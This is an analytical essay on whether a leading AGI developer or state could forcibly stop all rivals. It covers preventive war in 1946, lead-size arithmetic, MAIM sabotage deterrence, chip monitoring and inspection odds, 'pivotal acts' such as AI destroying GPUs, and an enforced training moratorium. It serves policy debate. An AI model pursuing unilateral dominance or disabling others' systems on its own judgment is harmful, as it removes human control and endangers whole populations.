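Dialogue Review gives Bostrom's three reasons why human governments pass up chances to dominate the world. They are averse to risk, and seldom risk everything for an even chance of doubling what they have. Their own members may turn against the plan. The losses in lives, money and public support would also have been enormous, since a first strike might have meant bombing 20 Soviet cities.

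By the official count, the United States did not have 20 bombs until 1948. Army Air Forces planners had considered how many it needed as early as September 1945, but in *Atomic Bomb Production* (Groves and Norstad, 1945), Groves called their number excessive. Neither side had long-range missiles, so American bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defenses.

Readers of Grace's guide argued about whether an attack could have succeeded. One thought the United States could have bombed Soviet cities in the first year, replaced its bombs quickly and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing several more cities might only have prompted Stalin to overrun the rest of Europe. The second reader seems closer to the truth. In April 1950, when the United States had a far larger arsenal,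 the American policy paper NSC-68 estimated that an atomic attack alone would not make the Soviet government surrender.

Keeping the Soviet Union stopped would have been harder still. Its physicists knew that a bomb was possible and roughly how to build one, so the United States would have had to occupy or inspect an enormous hostile country for decades. Drexler later rejected conquest as a way to stop other countries from developing nanotechnology for much the same reason.

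### The best historical parallel

The atomic bomb of 1946 is a much better example for critics of the proliferation argument than the ones they usually cite, such as reactors, recombinant DNA or encryption. Serious people believed that a nuclear war could end civilization. They expected the weapon to spread, had no good defense against it, and had just watched an attempt at agreement fail. The first country to have it was also the richest in the world. Anyone who found those premises sufficient should have considered a preventive war, as Russell and von Neumann did, yet most people still think such a war would have been a terrible wrong.

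We can't settle whether they are right by hindsight, because nobody in 1946 knew that the world would go at least 80 years without another nuclear attack. Suppose someone at the time expected a 30 percent chance of a later nuclear war that would kill 500 million people. A preventive war that killed 20 million but halved that risk would have prevented 75 million deaths on average. If it reduced the risk by only a tenth, it would have prevented 15 million deaths, fewer than it caused. The small stockpile and the problem of occupation make a tenth more plausible than a half.

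Defenders of the proliferation argument can therefore say that the power premise was false in 1946 and will be true of AGI. This difference is legitimate, but it makes their whole case depend on that premise. The difference also may not explain why people condemn preventive war. Many would object even if the expected benefits outweighed the harms, because the attackers would kill millions of innocent people to prevent a war that might never come.

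The second objection is weaker if stopping others kills nobody. Dialogue Review imagines a state that could disarm every other country by flipping a switch, with no deaths and no damage. An AGI that disabled chips without hurting anyone would be close to that, and would be easier to justify than bombing Moscow. But people would still have to live under whoever controlled the switch.

### How large a lead in AI would be

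*The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, states that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Bostrom's argument is more conditional. As Grace summarizes it, leading technology projects have historically been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals, and whether such a lead would be decisive depends on how fast AI improves once it can help improve itself.

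Suppose a developer's first doubling of capability takes eight months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. A rival follows the same path three months behind. When the rival starts, the leader is about 30 percent ahead. Fifteen and a half months after the leader started, it has doubled its capability five times and the rival a little more than twice, so the leader is nearly seven times as capable while still three months ahead. If every doubling took eight months, the leader would stay about 30 percent ahead.

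In a note that accompanies the summary, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that a small group could get so far ahead. New technologies usually spread, because their owners gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them to themselves. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thinks such a jump is conceivable but unlikely.

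Spending has grown since Christiano wrote this in 2014, and a company that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same output. One reader objected that a project able to outmatch the world's armies would not need to outproduce the whole economy. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war, and that a government would be more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm would be to seize everyone else's. The American order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to switch off its two best models within hours, supports his point about governments.

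The gaps between leading developers were narrow in late 2026. In late October the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a Google model first, and by mid-November models from Anthropic and OpenAI had both overtaken it. These rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company could have a larger lead in private. They also cannot rule out Bostrom's scenario, in which a small gap widens suddenly near the end of the race. But anyone who expects one developer to be able to stop all the others is predicting a change from the close race that outsiders can see.

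### Sabotage before anyone wins

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI cofounder Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that a state racing to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it could either lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and dominate them. The rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project first, by secretly spoiling its training runs, hacking it or, as a last resort, destroying its data centers. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to race.

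If they are right, the power premise is doubtful even before anyone has AGI. The United States built its first bomb at Los Alamos, out of reach of Japanese and German bombers, but a modern AI project depends on large, visible buildings full of chips. The prospect of a decisive advantage would itself prompt other states to attack those buildings.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a government can usually recognize a nuclear attack and retaliate afterward, whereas under MAIM it has to act before the damage is done. It therefore has to decide when an ordinary-looking training run has become a bid for domination. If it strikes too early, it may start a war over a system that posed no threat, and if it waits too long, the target may be able to defend itself.

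*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that the arrangement is stable only while states can see and sabotage one another's projects. Both conditions probably hold while training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep AI from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for foreign governments to break. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become hard to hack or sabotage covertly, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which it calls dangerously unstable. Iran had already put an enrichment plant inside a mountain, and a state could protect an AI project in a similar way.

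Monitoring rivals might make sabotage unnecessary. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the fear of losing makes a developer deploy AGI earlier than it would if it were alone. In the model, if reliable monitoring shows that the rival cannot deploy AGI for a long time, the leader can wait and work on safety, so it has little need to stop anyone by force. This conclusion depends on perfect monitoring, though, and the lead eventually runs out.

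### Keeping everyone stopped

A developer that destroyed every advanced chip would then have to prevent people from making more. In the online debate about pivotal acts, one skeptic argued that every government would regard the developer as an enemy, and that countries would rebuild their chip factories in a more hostile world. The developer would therefore have to become a world government or take over the existing ones. Another participant accepted that melting the chips once would not be enough, and suggested persuasion by AI or long-lasting nanomachines that kept destroying new chips. Both would require a far more capable AI than one that could carry out a single attack, and so one that would be far more dangerous if its builders had made a mistake.

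A peaceful version also needs extensive monitoring and enforcement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that can prove how people have used the chip, or block some uses. An international body would monitor the factories and keep a registry of chips and data centers, and national intelligence agencies would look for cheating.

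Their calculation for inspections applies the formula for many independent actors to compromised chips, and it shows how hard it would be to catch everyone. If inspectors take apart one in a thousand finished chips, chosen at random, they have a 63 percent chance of discovering a batch of 1,000 compromised chips, but less than a 10 percent chance of discovering a batch of 100. This may be good enough to catch somebody training a leading model, which takes huge numbers of chips. But Aarne and Petrie warn that compromising a single device might be enough to steal someone else's powerful trained model. Other layers of inspection would improve the odds, but states would have to maintain all of them for as long as the danger lasted.

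### What the intention provokes

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that planning a forcible stop does harm even if nobody carries it out. A company with such a plan would have to hire people who could tolerate a highly adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. The plan would also frighten other laboratories and governments, making cooperation on safety harder. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about sabotage, a known plan to shut down rivals would also give them a reason to strike first.

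Critch accepts that humanity may need ways to shut down a runaway AI but does not want AI companies to plan to use them unilaterally. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising abilities before it has AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Yudkowsky replied with his challenge to get gain-of-function research banned first.

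One commenter told Critch that AI companies already have more than enough reasons to race, so one more would change little. Another thought the drawbacks Critch raised hardly mattered because a unilateral act was so much more achievable than an agreement among governments. But nobody in the exchange estimated the probability of achieving either, and the American record of 1946 suggests that sometimes neither is achievable.

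When Critch later described a less threatening alternative, a worldwide network of devices that would disable computers running rogue AI, Yudkowsky asked who would control it and what would happen to countries that refused to take part. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his example to be frank about how frightening such acts are. The reply is fair because a plan may sound gentle merely because its author has left out how it would be enforced. But Yudkowsky is also conceding that this power has serious downsides.

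### The dangers of global control

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) observes that a state that used superintelligence to stop all other AI programs would make its own dominance permanent. It is also unclear whether such a state could stay internally stable, since a faction inside the government or an engineer who had hidden a backdoor in the system might end up in charge.

Maxwell Tabarrok, who wrote the essay on quantum mechanics as a possible black ball, goes further and argues that a global surveillance state would make extinction more likely. To last, it would have to crush dissent, and states have often killed their own people on a huge scale. It would want to suppress any invention that might shift the balance of power, including those that could protect people. It would also need nuclear weapons and powerful AI to stay in control, so it would have to build the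 technologies it was supposed to prevent. Tabarrok adds that governments often make problems worse even when they could solve them, as when they subsidize farming that pollutes.

Readers complained that Tabarrok treated Bostrom's analysis of surveillance as a recommendation. One also suggested that strong controls on a few activities might be needed only during a dangerous period. Tabarrok replied that governments rarely give such powers back. The readers are mostly right about Bostrom, but Tabarrok's reply raises a serious problem for the proliferation argument, because if the holder of AGI must keep everyone else stopped until the danger ends, it also decides when the danger has ended.

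The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point in a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom had said little about the downsides of stronger global governance because they were well known, but Hanson thought researchers should look for unfamiliar downsides as carefully as for unfamiliar benefits. He cited the legal saying that "bad cases make bad law" to warn against designing institutions around extreme but unlikely scenarios. He also hadn't seen any data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage over time. Past trends can't establish what AGI will make possible, but the lack of such data is a reason not to base the spread premise on a general rule about technology.

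### No precedent

One participant in the LessWrong debate challenged believers in pivotal acts to name one from the last three billion years. The participant argued that people make complex systems safe mostly by adding many layers of protection, as at a nuclear power plant, and seldom through one heroic intervention. Readers of Grace's guide had proposed the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men with better weapons overthrew large empires. But European diseases contributed greatly to the Spanish victories, and many local people who resented their rulers joined the Spaniards.

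Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, called the lack of a past pivotal act a very weak argument. He wrote that AGI would be new in world history and need not have small effects just because earlier inventions did. He thinks humanity will die unless someone uses some new technology to stop AGI from spreading.

Bensinger is right that the lack of precedent doesn't make a pivotal act impossible. But the power premise is that some actor will be able to stop all the others, which needs its own evidence. The novelty of AGI also weakens any appeal to history in support of his argument. If we can learn nothing from past inventions about how much power AGI will confer, we can learn little from them about how likely it is to spread.

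### A ban that states enforce

In March 2023 Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* magazine that states stop everyone before AGI exists, through an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the limit as algorithms improved. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and nuclear-armed members should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange.

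This relies on force, as a pivotal act does, but differs in almost every other respect. Nobody has to build a safe AGI first or trust the company that did. The rule is public, it binds the countries that enforce it, and a country can avoid attack by complying. The enforcers also need less power, since a coalition of the strongest states only has to be stronger than the states that stay out.

Critics said the plan made sense only for someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky. One commenter who put the risk below 20 percent called it absolutely insane. But the plan could make sense even at a lower estimate if the ban reduced the risk enough. If a ban cut the chance that AI kills all eight billion people from 10 percent to 5 percent, it would save 400 million lives on average. A two-point rise in the chance of a nuclear war that killed a billion people would kill 20 million on average. If the ban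 cut the risk from AI by only a tenth of a percentage point, because secret projects went on or because the estimate of 10 percent was mistaken, it would save only 8 million.

The danger of enforcing a moratorium also depends on who refuses to join. A coalition that included the United States and China could probably deter a small country without using force. If either of them stayed out, an airstrike on its data centers could start the nuclear war that the critics feared. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that China must be able to see that the United States is not seeking an advantage. The Baruch Plan did not offer that assurance, because the United States would have kept its bombs until everyone else had accepted inspection. A moratorium that shut down American data centers first would be more credible, but the United States would give up its lead before it knew whether China would agree.
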